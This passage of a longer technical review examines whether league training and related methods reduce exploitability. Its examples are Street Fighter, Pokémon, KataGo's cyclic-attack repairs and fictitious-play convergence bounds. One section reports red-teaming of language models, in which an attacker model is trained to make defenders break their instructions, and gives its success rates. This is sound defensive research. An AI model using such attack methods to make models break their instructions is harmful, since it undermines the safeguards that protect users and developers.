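The adversary's starting policy matters most against strong agents. An adversary that starts with random moves may never win, and then it has no reward to learn from. The adversaries in *VGC-Bench* therefore start from a policy that imitates human players. The drawback, as with AlphaStar's exploiters, is that they are more likely to find attacks that resemble human play.

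The training budget also limits the test. If the adversary's win rate is still rising when training stops, the final figure understates what it could have done with more time. Search can help with attacks that need precise calculation, but it slows every training game.

Giving the adversary access to the agent's outputs makes the test stricter. Human opponents on Battle.net couldn't see AlphaStar's move probabilities, so an attack that relies on them may be impractical for outsiders. It still proves that the weakness exists.

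Restarting the adversary's training matters because a run can get stuck. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is less than 3%. VGC-Bench recommends repeating the test whenever an adversary falls short of a 100% win rate. The best run is the most informative, since each run gives a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

### How an agent can become harder to exploit but stay just as exploitable

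A repair can make a weakness harder to find without making it less damaging. If a repair adds two steps to an attack, and an untrained adversary takes each step 10% of the time, the adversary needs roughly a hundred times as long to discover the attack. Once it has, it may win as often as before.

A plot of the adversary's win rate against its training steps would separate the two effects. If the win rate against the repaired agent rises later but reaches the same level, the repair has increased the training an attack requires without lowering exploitability.

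Making a winning strategy harder to find still helps against attackers with limited resources. But if others can copy the strategy, as they could with the cannon rushes in AlphaStar's replays, only the first attacker has to find it.

### A league-trained agent in Street Fighter

The most direct test of league training is in *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a set of fighting games for comparing training methods. Two agents both play Ryu in Street Fighter II and see only the screen pixels. The league has one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen, and it follows AlphaStar's rules for choosing opponents.

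The researchers compared the league with four other ways of training two players: independent training, two-timescale training, FSP and PSRO. In independent training, two agents learn at the same time, each against the other's current version. Two-timescale training is the same except that one agent learns much more slowly. The researchers also tested the agent that the league, FSP and PSRO started from. That agent had trained only against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

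The highest-rated agent from each method was frozen, and an adversary was trained against it with PPO until the adversary stopped improving. The PPO settings were the same each time to make the comparison fair. The table gives the adversaries' win rates for the left and right sides of the screen, averaged over three random seeds.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | New adversary's win rate |
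|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| FSP | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Built-in opponent only | not given | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Built-in computer player | none | 1,395 / 1,541 | not tested |

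The league had the highest Elo on the left by a wide margin. On the right it came third, behind PSRO and the game's own computer player, although the 14-point gap to PSRO was negligible. Its average Elo over both sides was clearly the highest.

The league's agent was rated 600 Elo points above the independently trained one, a gap that would normally mean winning about 97% of games between them. This lead made almost no difference against newly trained adversaries, which beat the two agents 94% and 96% of the time.

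Li and colleagues' results support a much weaker claim than their conclusion that methods such as league training and PSRO can make agents more robust. They drew that conclusion because the agent that trained only against the built-in opponent was even easier to exploit. The adversary's win rate was 99% against that agent and 94% against the league-trained one. But independent training reduced it to an average of 93.5% with about a fourteenth of the training steps. Having a learning opponent may help a little, but there is no sign that the league's exploiters or its choice of old opponents added anything. With three seeds and a spread of up to five percentage points, the experiment couldn't have detected a small benefit anyway.

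Li and colleagues' other conclusion, that none of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium, is much better supported, since an equilibrium agent would hold every adversary to a win rate of about 50%. The weaknesses were simple enough that human players also beat the agents fairly consistently, by staying in a defensive position and using well-timed low kicks.

Results within the league would have given a very different impression, because at one stage of training the left main agent had a high win rate against every right-side agent except the current main agent.

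The 94% is harder to apply to AlphaStar, whose agents trained for hundreds of times as many steps and started from human play. DeepMind's own league agents were very weak without human play. Li and colleagues also compare only the adversaries' final win rates, so their table would not show whether the league made its agents slower to exploit. No one has repeated the experiment at a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 dissertation by one of the researchers, repeats the 2024 figures. The FootsiesGym study of July 2026 tested PFSP without exploiters and also found no significant advantage over ordinary PPO against new adversaries.

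### Four Pokémon agents and a weak starting point

VGC-Bench applies the same test to the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, where each player has two Pokémon in play and both players choose their actions simultaneously. The researchers trained agents to play with 1, 3, 10 or 30 different teams and froze the highest-rated agent from each group. All four had first learned to imitate people and then improved through self-play, fictitious play or double oracle, an algorithm closely related to PSRO. After 3 million training steps, a new adversary won about 100% of its games against each of them.

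The adversaries started from a policy that only imitated people and had won just 4 of 100 games against the best one-team agent, which won games against a world championship qualifier. After reinforcement learning, the adversaries almost never lost to that agent, though they may still have been weak against other opponents.

The results for the other three agents need a little more caution, because VGC-Bench defines exploitability by the worst combination of teams. An agent that can play 30 teams may lose partly because one of them is bad against the adversary's team. The one-team agent can't have a bad matchup of this kind, since both sides use the same team.

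### An agent that computes an equilibrium for each move

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) takes a different approach to the same format. At every decision, the agent builds a table that pairs each of its options with each of its opponent's. It estimates the value of each pair by looking ahead and applying a neural network to the positions it reaches. It then finds an approximate equilibrium for the table using counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm from computer poker that gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. The agent picks its move at random according to the resulting probabilities.

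Yu tested the agent with a local best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) uses this method to test poker programs quickly. At each decision, the opponent uses the probabilities of the agent's possible moves to pick the best reply, according to a fixed estimate of what follows. It doesn't learn a plan for the whole game. Tests with this opponent still showed that leading poker programs of 2016 were more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

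In Yu's version, the opponent also knew all the hidden information, but not which move the agent was about to draw. For comparison, Yu replaced CFR with decoupled UCT, a search method in which each side favours moves that have worked well so far, without computing an equilibrium. The two agents were evenly matched head to head, with decoupled UCT winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. The table gives the local best response's win rate against each agent, over 256 games per entry.

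| How the agent picks its move | CFR | Decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable move | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| At random, favouring probable moves | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| At random from the full mixture | 49.6% | 83.6% |

When playing from the full mixture, the equilibrium version lost about half its games to the opponent, while the other version lost 83.6%. Games between the two versions had not revealed this difference. The first row also shows how much the CFR agent's resistance to exploitation depends on randomness. With the same network and search, it became easy to exploit when it always played its most probable move.

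The tests were too different to show that PokaiTrainer is close to unexploitable while the VGC-Bench agents are hopeless. The VGC-Bench adversaries could learn to exploit any part of the game. Yu's opponent, a local best response, replied within the agent's own table, using the agent's own estimates of each position's value. If the agent wrongly rates a losing position as good, this opponent uses the same estimate and won't deliberately steer the game there.

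This matters because the agent does have such errors. Yu found that its network was too optimistic early in games and, on average, gave slightly positive values to test positions that were certain losses. The table also leaves out many of the opponent's options. In games against people, it included the pair of actions the human chose on only 64% of the turns where this could be checked. The local best response could never use the missing actions, and it copied the agent's own choices of which Pokémon to bring, although Yu notes that this selection is the first thing human opponents learn to predict.

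Yu acknowledges that the calculation within the table doesn't cover errors from missing options or the network. The 49.6% is therefore good evidence that the agent correctly solves its own simplified version of each decision, but much weaker evidence about the full game. A full test would train an adversary against the frozen agent, as VGC-Bench does. Time is an obvious obstacle. The agent took about 2.7 seconds per decision in its faster setting, so 3 million decisions would take roughly three months on one machine, though several machines could share the work.

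A little evidence comes from people who played the agent repeatedly. In 83 private matches, opponents knew what they were facing and received a list of the agent's move probabilities after each game. The most persistent opponent played 72 games, of which the agent won 27 of the first 36 and 21 of the last 36. Against the next most persistent opponent, the agent's wins rose from 10 of 17 to 12 of 17. Yu says these results neither show nor rule out that a determined opponent can adapt.

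### A trained adversary that missed the best attack

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, June 2026) reports lower exploitability after league training, but in a very different kind of game. Six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims the next unit or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit, while two or more claimers waste a fraction c of it and split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received least. The agents' goal is to share fairly, and the adversary is a free-rider that joins them and tries to get as much as it can.

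The game isn't zero-sum, so Savcı measures exploitation by dividing the free-rider's share of the resource by a fair share. A score of 1 is fair, and a score of 6 means the free-rider took everything. One set of teams trained against a fixed free-rider that always claimed. Another set trained in a PSRO league, which repeatedly added a newly trained free-rider to the pool of opponents. Savcı then froze the teams and trained a new free-rider against each. A third set, also league-trained, faced both a trained free-rider and a simple script that always claims, and the last column gives the worse of the two results.

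| Waste c | Fixed adversary in training | League in training | League, trained free-rider or script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

League training has a large and consistent advantage against newly trained free-riders. At c = 0.9, the free-rider got 20% of the resource from a league-trained team and 37% from a team trained against the fixed adversary. A fair share is about 17%.

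However, the benefit may not come from the league itself. Savcı also trained teams against one free-rider that learned alongside them, and against a group of four. At the two waste levels compared (0.3 and 0.5), the results were statistically indistinguishable from the league's. The benefit seems to come from training against an opponent that learns, and keeping a growing pool of old opponents made no measurable difference.

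A more serious problem with the test is that the trained free-rider missed a much better strategy. At c = 0.9, the script, which always claims, earned 66% of the resource from a league-trained team, more than three times what the trained free-rider had managed. The trained free-rider had learned that the team would contest its claims, so it hardly claimed anything until the last quarter of the game. The script kept claiming anyway, and the team couldn't keep contesting profitably, because an agent that contests a claim at this waste level gets only 0.05 of a unit. Savcı therefore describes the defence as deterrence rather than immunity.

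The trained free-rider was not a best response, since a simple one-line rule did far better. A researcher who had used only reinforcement learning would have reported a score of 1.20 and concluded that the team was almost safe. Trying a few simple scripts as well takes little effort, and in this case it more than tripled the lower bound.

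## Repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go and language models

One newly trained adversary can reveal a weakness, but it takes several rounds of attack and repair to see whether the repairs accumulate. Researchers have measured this most closely in Go, using KataGo, the strongest public program at the time. KataGo learned by self-play rather than in a league, so its weaknesses are not direct evidence against leagues. But its repairs closely followed the loop of attack and defence, and researchers recorded the resources most rounds required.

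### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a group of stones comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as a human amateur would, but it fails to do so and loses the whole ring. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

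Wang, Gleave and colleagues discovered the attack in 2022 by training an adversary against a frozen KataGo network, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). This was their second round. Their first adversary had won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead by tricking it into ending the game too early. A fixed rule against that trick made the first adversary lose all of its next 1,000 games. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it learned to use the ring.

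KataGo normally looks ahead before it moves, and this search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, but the cyclic adversary still won 97% of games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of games. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

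### KataGo's own repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's training began starting 0.08% of self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against repaired networks, which took 1,155 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for one day), about half what the original adversary had needed. The adversary then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack, but a slightly different one.

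The adversary did need more training to gain each percentage point of win rate against the repaired KataGo than against the original. Wang and colleagues thought that giving KataGo much more of this defensive training might eventually make an attack infeasible.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that hope on two later networks. The table shows how the best new cyclic adversary performed at 4,096 visits after each stage of repair. The last column compares the computation used to produce the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to produce KataGo.

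| KataGo network | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before repairs | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 9% |

The adversaries had different training schedules, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to exploit. But there is no sign that another year of repairs made it harder to exploit.

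The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another adversary, with 6% of KataGo's compute, won 91% of games at 512 visits using what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

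In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the previous cyclic adversary won 3% at 4,096. But the next cyclic adversary reached the 75% in the table after 293 GPU-days of further training, compared with 1,098 for the one before it. It also won 56% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversary was slow because of its training schedule and bad luck, so the shorter training may not reflect a weaker KataGo.

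Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but a cyclic adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (October 2024) tested ResTNet, which combines both designs, against the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues describe ResTNet as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to later versions.

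### Nine rounds of alternating training

KataGo's developer gave only a tiny share of training to cyclic positions in order to keep the program's ordinary playing strength. Tseng and colleagues instead put robustness first. They began with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary, then alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds.

In the defence half of each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Training stopped when its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The researchers then froze the defended agent and trained the adversary against it. In most rounds, the defender searched very little at first, and the researchers increased its search each time the adversary's win rate reached a threshold, usually 75%. The last column shows how far each adversary got.

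| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most search the adversary trained against, visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Learning to stop a known attack took little compute. The nine defences used 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacks used 5,114, or 18 times as many. Each defended agent soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%.

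Up to round 8, the defence seemed to be winning. The first adversary reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, whereas the fifth reached only 32 visits in 862 GPU-days. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own targets when those targets used as few as 16 visits. A developer who stopped there could have concluded that few weaknesses remained.

The ninth adversary showed that this would have been a mistake. It trained for longer than most, and the researchers changed its training games to match the test conditions more closely. It beat every defended agent, including the three that had seemed robust. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that the adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 had got stuck on poor versions of the attack. Problems in the attackers' own training can cause a decline like that of AlphaStar's main exploiters, although the Go experiment doesn't establish that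 this happened in AlphaStar.

The final defended agent faced three adversaries it had never met in training. One was the ninth adversary. The other two had no access to the defended agents from earlier rounds; one started from an early adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and the other from the original cyclic adversary.

| Adversary's starting point | Share of defender's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
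|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary from round 8 | 26% | not given | 59% | 42% |
| Early, non-cyclic adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | not given |
| Original cyclic adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | not given |

The defender's compute includes KataGo's original training and all the adversaries it trained against, so the shares would be larger if measured against KataGo's training alone.

At 512 visits, already well above human level, nine rounds of repair gave little protection. The adversary with the non-cyclic start won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo. The repairs helped much more at 4,096 visits, where both separately trained adversaries almost always lost and their progress had levelled off when training stopped.

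The ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits is below 50%, so by itself it gives no useful lower bound on exploitability. But the adversary did not win by playing Go well. A human amateur could stop its attack almost every time, so its wins still show a serious fault in a program that plays far better than any person.

The results don't fit endless cycling. With at least 16 visits, later defended agents typically beat all the earlier adversaries, so old attacks did not start working again. The adversaries could also generally still beat earlier defended agents. Each defence worked against too few versions of the attack. All nine adversaries used rings, and they differed mainly in the ring's location, size and contents. A person who had learned to stop one version could almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo learned each defence without learning one that worked in general.

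The extra training also made the agent weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network beat the final defended agent in 66% of games. Robustness need not reduce ordinary strength, since an equilibrium strategy in Go would have both.

### Comparing the nine rounds with a league

Tseng and colleagues' procedure resembles a very small league in which one main agent and one exploiter take turns learning. AlphaStar's league differed in several ways that might have mattered.

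| | Nine rounds in Go | AlphaStar's league |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | One at a time, nine in total | Nine learning at once, with hundreds of saved copies |
| Start of a new attack | The previous adversary | Usually the supervised agent for main exploiters, and sometimes for league exploiters |
| Past attackers | No new games, but old games stay in the training data | Saved as players, with more games against those that still win |
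| Search for shared weaknesses | No separate attacker for this | League exploiters train against all saved players |
| Timing | Defender stays frozen during an attack | Main agents and exploiters learn at the same time |

The Go experiment's method of keeping past attackers is unlikely to explain the failure. The final defended agent still beat the first eight adversaries, so it had not forgotten how to stop them. PFSP would have given those adversaries few games because the agent already beat them.

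The lack of resets is a more plausible cause. Every adversary in the series inherited the cyclic attack from the one before it, which made it easy to vary the ring and gave little reason to try something else. The evidence on fresh starts is mixed. The gift adversary and one of the separately trained adversaries started from the same early checkpoint, before the cyclic attack had appeared. The gift adversary found a new kind of attack on KataGo's December 2023 network, but the other rediscovered the ring when it trained against the nine-round defender. Tseng and colleagues used both only to test finished agents and didn't train a defender against a series of adversaries that each started afresh, so their experiment can't show whether resets would have produced a better defence.

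The number of attackers may matter even more. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender might learn a general defence from a much larger collection of attacks, since stopping each known attack takes little compute. But their adversaries took an average of 568 GPU-days each to train. Training a hundred would take about 57,000 GPU-days, twice the total compute used for the final defended agent. A league in Go would need far more compute or a much more efficient way to train exploiters.

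A league exploiter might have added less, because the successful adversaries in Go already beat earlier defended agents as well as their own targets. The ring was a shared weakness that training had exposed many times without producing a defence that worked against new versions of it. A league exploiter could have produced more examples of the same kind, but these might have led to another narrow defence.

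It is also unclear what difference simultaneous learning would have made. It might have cut some attacks short, but it would also have let repairs begin without waiting for several hundred GPU-days of further attack.

Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as PSRO as possible defences, and Wang and colleagues also name AlphaStar's league, but neither paper tests such a method in Go. The small league in Street Fighter II had resets, league exploiters and saved opponents, and new adversaries still beat its agents 94% of the time. Adding these features to the Go experiment may therefore not have been enough, although the Street Fighter agents were much weaker players overall.

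### More opponents in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested the effect of the number of opponents separately from most other features of a league. They trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. The agent and its opponents took turns learning, and each trained for the same number of steps. The setup had no resets and no exploiters with special roles. The researchers then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps, twice as long as the agent had trained.

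In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform one trained with a population of 80 opponents. The number of steps generally rose with population size, though the results were noisy.

This is fairly direct evidence that a varied population can make an agent harder to exploit, but the protection required much more training. Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as many steps in total as self-play, so the defender with 80 opponents used 81 times as many, and exploiting it took the attacker roughly twice as long. Each extra opponent also seemed to help less as the population grew.

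With enough training, adversaries outperformed the population-trained agents on average, but their average results against self-play agents got worse late in training. The scores after 50 million steps alone would therefore make self-play look more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training was less stable against self-play agents. Keeping each adversary's best version would avoid penalising an attack because its performance later declined.

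The result was different in the second game, Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to work it out from that player's movements. Adversaries found no weakness in the agents until the researchers changed the game to let players send each other messages that had no effect on play. Agents trained against two opponents were then clearly more robust than self-play agents, but training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. Adversaries had to train for at least as many steps as the agent before they outperformed it, and even after twice as many steps their attack was not very strong.

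Czempin and Gleave's explanation is that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, so a few opponents can cover them, while Laser Tag allows more variety. If that is right, the population an agent needs depends on how many different strategies a game contains rather than on how many positions it has. A complicated game with few sensible plans would then need only a small population. StarCraft II has many plans that counter one another, and the cyclic attack in Go has many versions that a neural network seems to treat as different, so a small population probably wouldn't be enough for either game. The experiment covered only two small games, so it can't show how large a population StarCraft II or Go would need.

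### Language models trained against an attacker

Developers of language models have started to use a similar method. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model together with several defending models. The attacker earned a reward for making a defender break its instructions, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow type of attack. Using several defenders with different weaknesses encouraged more variety, which is also why leagues use varied opponents. OpenAI then used attacks from the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to train its production model GPT-5.6.

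In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in a set of scenarios kept out of that model's training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people for a 2025 competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. On other held-out groups of attacks and tasks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the group. OpenAI ran these tests on its own model. GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6 and revise it, but the researchers had not trained GPT-Red further against the finished model. KataGo also beat its old adversary until further training made that adversary effective again, so the low success rate is weak evidence about what a newly trained attacker could do.

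A smaller project did test a finished defender with attacks that adapted to it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender in a similar game, then attacked the defender directly with three established automated methods that had played no part in the game. These methods succeeded between 45% and 62% of the time against the original model, and between 7% and 25% of the time against the defender.

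## Whether league training approaches a Nash equilibrium

No known convergence proof covers AlphaStar's league, because the proofs rely on conditions that the league doesn't meet. They cover two simpler methods that it resembles, fictitious play and double oracle (the algorithm behind PSRO). Both methods converge to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, but this can take an enormous number of steps.

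### Fictitious play converges only on average

In fictitious play, two players repeat a game, each time playing a best response to the mixture of moves the other has made so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games. Researchers usually measure the remaining distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response. In a symmetric game where both play the same mixture x, the gap is twice the exploitability E(x).

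Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, analyzes fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors when a fixed rule breaks ties between best responses. Each player plays one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on, with each run two steps longer than the last. After 900 steps, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. A best response to this mix gains only 20/900, or about 0.02, per game.

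However, the last 59 of those steps were all scissors, so the latest strategy is still as exploitable as it was at the start.

### How slow fictitious play can be

Robinson's proof implies that in a game with m moves for one player and n for the other, the gap after t steps is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For a 10-by-10 game, this bound is t^(−1/18), so reaching a gap of 0.1 could take 10¹⁸ steps, ignoring constants. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of t^(−1/2) for all games, which would reach the same gap in about 100 steps. Rock-paper-scissors converges at this rate.

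The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, showed that the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) in a game where one player scores a point whenever both choose the same one of n numbers. But their example relies on ties between best responses being broken unfavorably at every step. With a fixed tie-breaking rule, play in this game converges at the rate Karlin conjectured.

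Wang constructed a 10-by-10 game in which fictitious play converges at a rate of only t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the opening step. The game combines three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play spends a long time in one copy, moves to the next and eventually returns. The copies affect one another, so each visit undoes earlier progress.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to a family of games. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after a set first move. They checked the construction with Lean, a program for verifying proofs.

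If we ignore constants, the gap after t steps is t^(−1/k), so it reaches 0.1 after 10^k steps. The last column gives the gap after 900 steps, which is roughly the number of players in AlphaStar's league.

| k | Moves per player | Steps for a gap of 0.1 | Gap after 900 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 11 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 116 | 10,000,000,000 | 0.51 |

These games are built to be difficult, and the constants could change the figures considerably. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on random games suggested a rate close to Karlin's. The rate in StarCraft II is unknown. But since k can be arbitrarily large, no single rate of the form t^(−c), with c > 0, holds for every game. The guarantee that fictitious play converges therefore puts almost no limit on how exploitable its average strategy is after limited training.

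Averaging causes part of the slowness. After 900 steps, a new best response changes the average by only about 0.1%, however useful it is. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight of each new response to minimize the gap, subject to a small minimum weight that stops the method from getting stuck. They prove that the gap then shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps, with a constant that depends on the game. But choosing the weight requires calculating the gap, and that requires exact best responses, which a StarCraft league couldn't compute.

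### Double oracle and PSRO

Double oracle keeps a set of strategies for each player and works in rounds.

1. Start with one strategy for each player.
2. Make a table of results between the strategies found so far, and compute its equilibrium.
3. Search the whole game for each player's best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture.
4. If neither response does better than the equilibrium, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the sets and return to step 2.

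PSRO replaces the exact search in step 3 with reinforcement learning and allows other mixtures in step 2. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) shows that a uniform mixture turns PSRO into fictitious play. It also shows that putting all the weight on the newest strategy makes every strategy a response to the one before, as in the crudest form of self-play. PFSP can be seen as another choice of mixture, although AlphaStar's league also trains many agents at once and keeps updating the same main agents.

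Double oracle must stop, because every round before the last adds a new pure strategy (a complete plan with no random choices) and a finite game has finitely many. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of pure strategies. Sometimes double oracle needs them all, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three moves. In larger games, this bound is too large to be useful. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies that behave differently.

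In practice, double oracle often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to find strong strategies, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) note in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*. But they prove it can take exponentially long. In their main example, both players choose a number from 0 to n − 1. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

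Suppose double oracle starts with 0. The best response is 1, which wins two points. The next best responses are 2, 3, and so on up to n − 1. If players choose their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, k choices are enough to specify any of 2^k numbers. With k = 20, the game has a short description but more than a million numbers, and double oracle goes through them one by one.

This example also shows that results within a league can be misleading. Every new number beats all earlier ones, so a Nash mixture over the strategies found so far puts all its weight on the newest. DeepMind saw a similar pattern among AlphaStar's main agents and took it as a sign of steady progress. Progress in the number game is real too, but until the last round the newest strategy still loses to the next number by two points, the largest possible loss.

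Zhang and Sandholm's results depend on different assumptions about where the algorithm starts and how it breaks ties. In each game below, the number of rounds double oracle needs grows exponentially with k, while the size of the game grows only linearly.

| Zero-sum game | Starting strategies | How the algorithm settles ties | Accuracy that takes exponentially long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a string of k digits | Any | Any way | Exact equilibrium only |
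| Larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by one | Random | No ties arise | A fixed error that doesn't shrink with k |
| Larger number wins, without the bonus | Random | Worst choice of best response | A fixed error that doesn't shrink with k |
| One random round out of k, with a tree structure | Worst case | Worst choice of equilibrium and best response | An error of order 1/k |

The number game with the bonus is the most worrying of these because its slow convergence doesn't depend on unlucky tie-breaking. Its players can't see each other's earlier digits, and StarCraft also hides information from its players. The string-guessing game is less worrying because double oracle finds a good approximate equilibrium in a reasonable number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm also give an example that takes exponentially many rounds but isn't zero-sum. These results don't imply that StarCraft is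 a bad case, but they rule out a general guarantee that methods of this kind converge quickly.

### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

Double oracle can also become more exploitable before it converges. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies, A, B and C. B beats A by one point, C beats B by two points, and A and C draw.

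Both players start with A, which has an exploitability of 1 because B beats it by one point. Double oracle then adds B. In the game restricted to A and B, the equilibrium is always to play B, but B loses to C by two points, so exploitability rises to 2. A developer who ran out of time here would have been better off stopping a round earlier. The next round adds C, which reduces exploitability to zero. McAleer and colleagues add up both players' losses, so their figures for the first two rounds are 2 and 4.

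The problem is that double oracle ignores C when it chooses a mixture of A and B. McAleer and colleagues' alternative, anytime double oracle, restricts a player to the strategies found so far but lets the opponent use any strategy in the game. It picks the mixture with the best worst-case result, which in the example is A two thirds of the time and B one third. B and C each gain 2/3 of a point on average against this mixture, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3.

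Exploitability cannot rise in anytime double oracle, because adding a strategy gives the player more mixtures to choose from, and the player can keep the old mixture if no new one is better. The method also reaches an equilibrium in at most as many rounds as there are pure strategies, provided that it picks a new best response whenever one exists.

However, it must consider every possible opponent to find the right mixture. Anytime PSRO, the version for large games, replaces them all with one opponent that keeps learning while the mixture changes, so the guarantee no longer holds. If this opponent never discovers C, the method accounts only for B beating A, shifts its mixture towards B and can end up with an exploitability of 2 again. The same problem arises in AlphaStar when its exploiters fail to discover an attack.

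Anytime PSRO still did well in McAleer and colleagues' experiments, where its exploitability tended not to rise in several small games, including Leduc, a simplified form of poker. In a game with continuous actions, where they estimated exploitability by training adversaries, ordinary PSRO took about 5 million episodes to become as hard to exploit as its random starting strategy.

### Conditions AlphaStar's league doesn't meet

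Like fictitious play and double oracle, AlphaStar trained agents against a mixture of past strategies, and papers on those methods often cite it as a success for them. However, its league differs from the versions in the convergence proofs in at least five ways.

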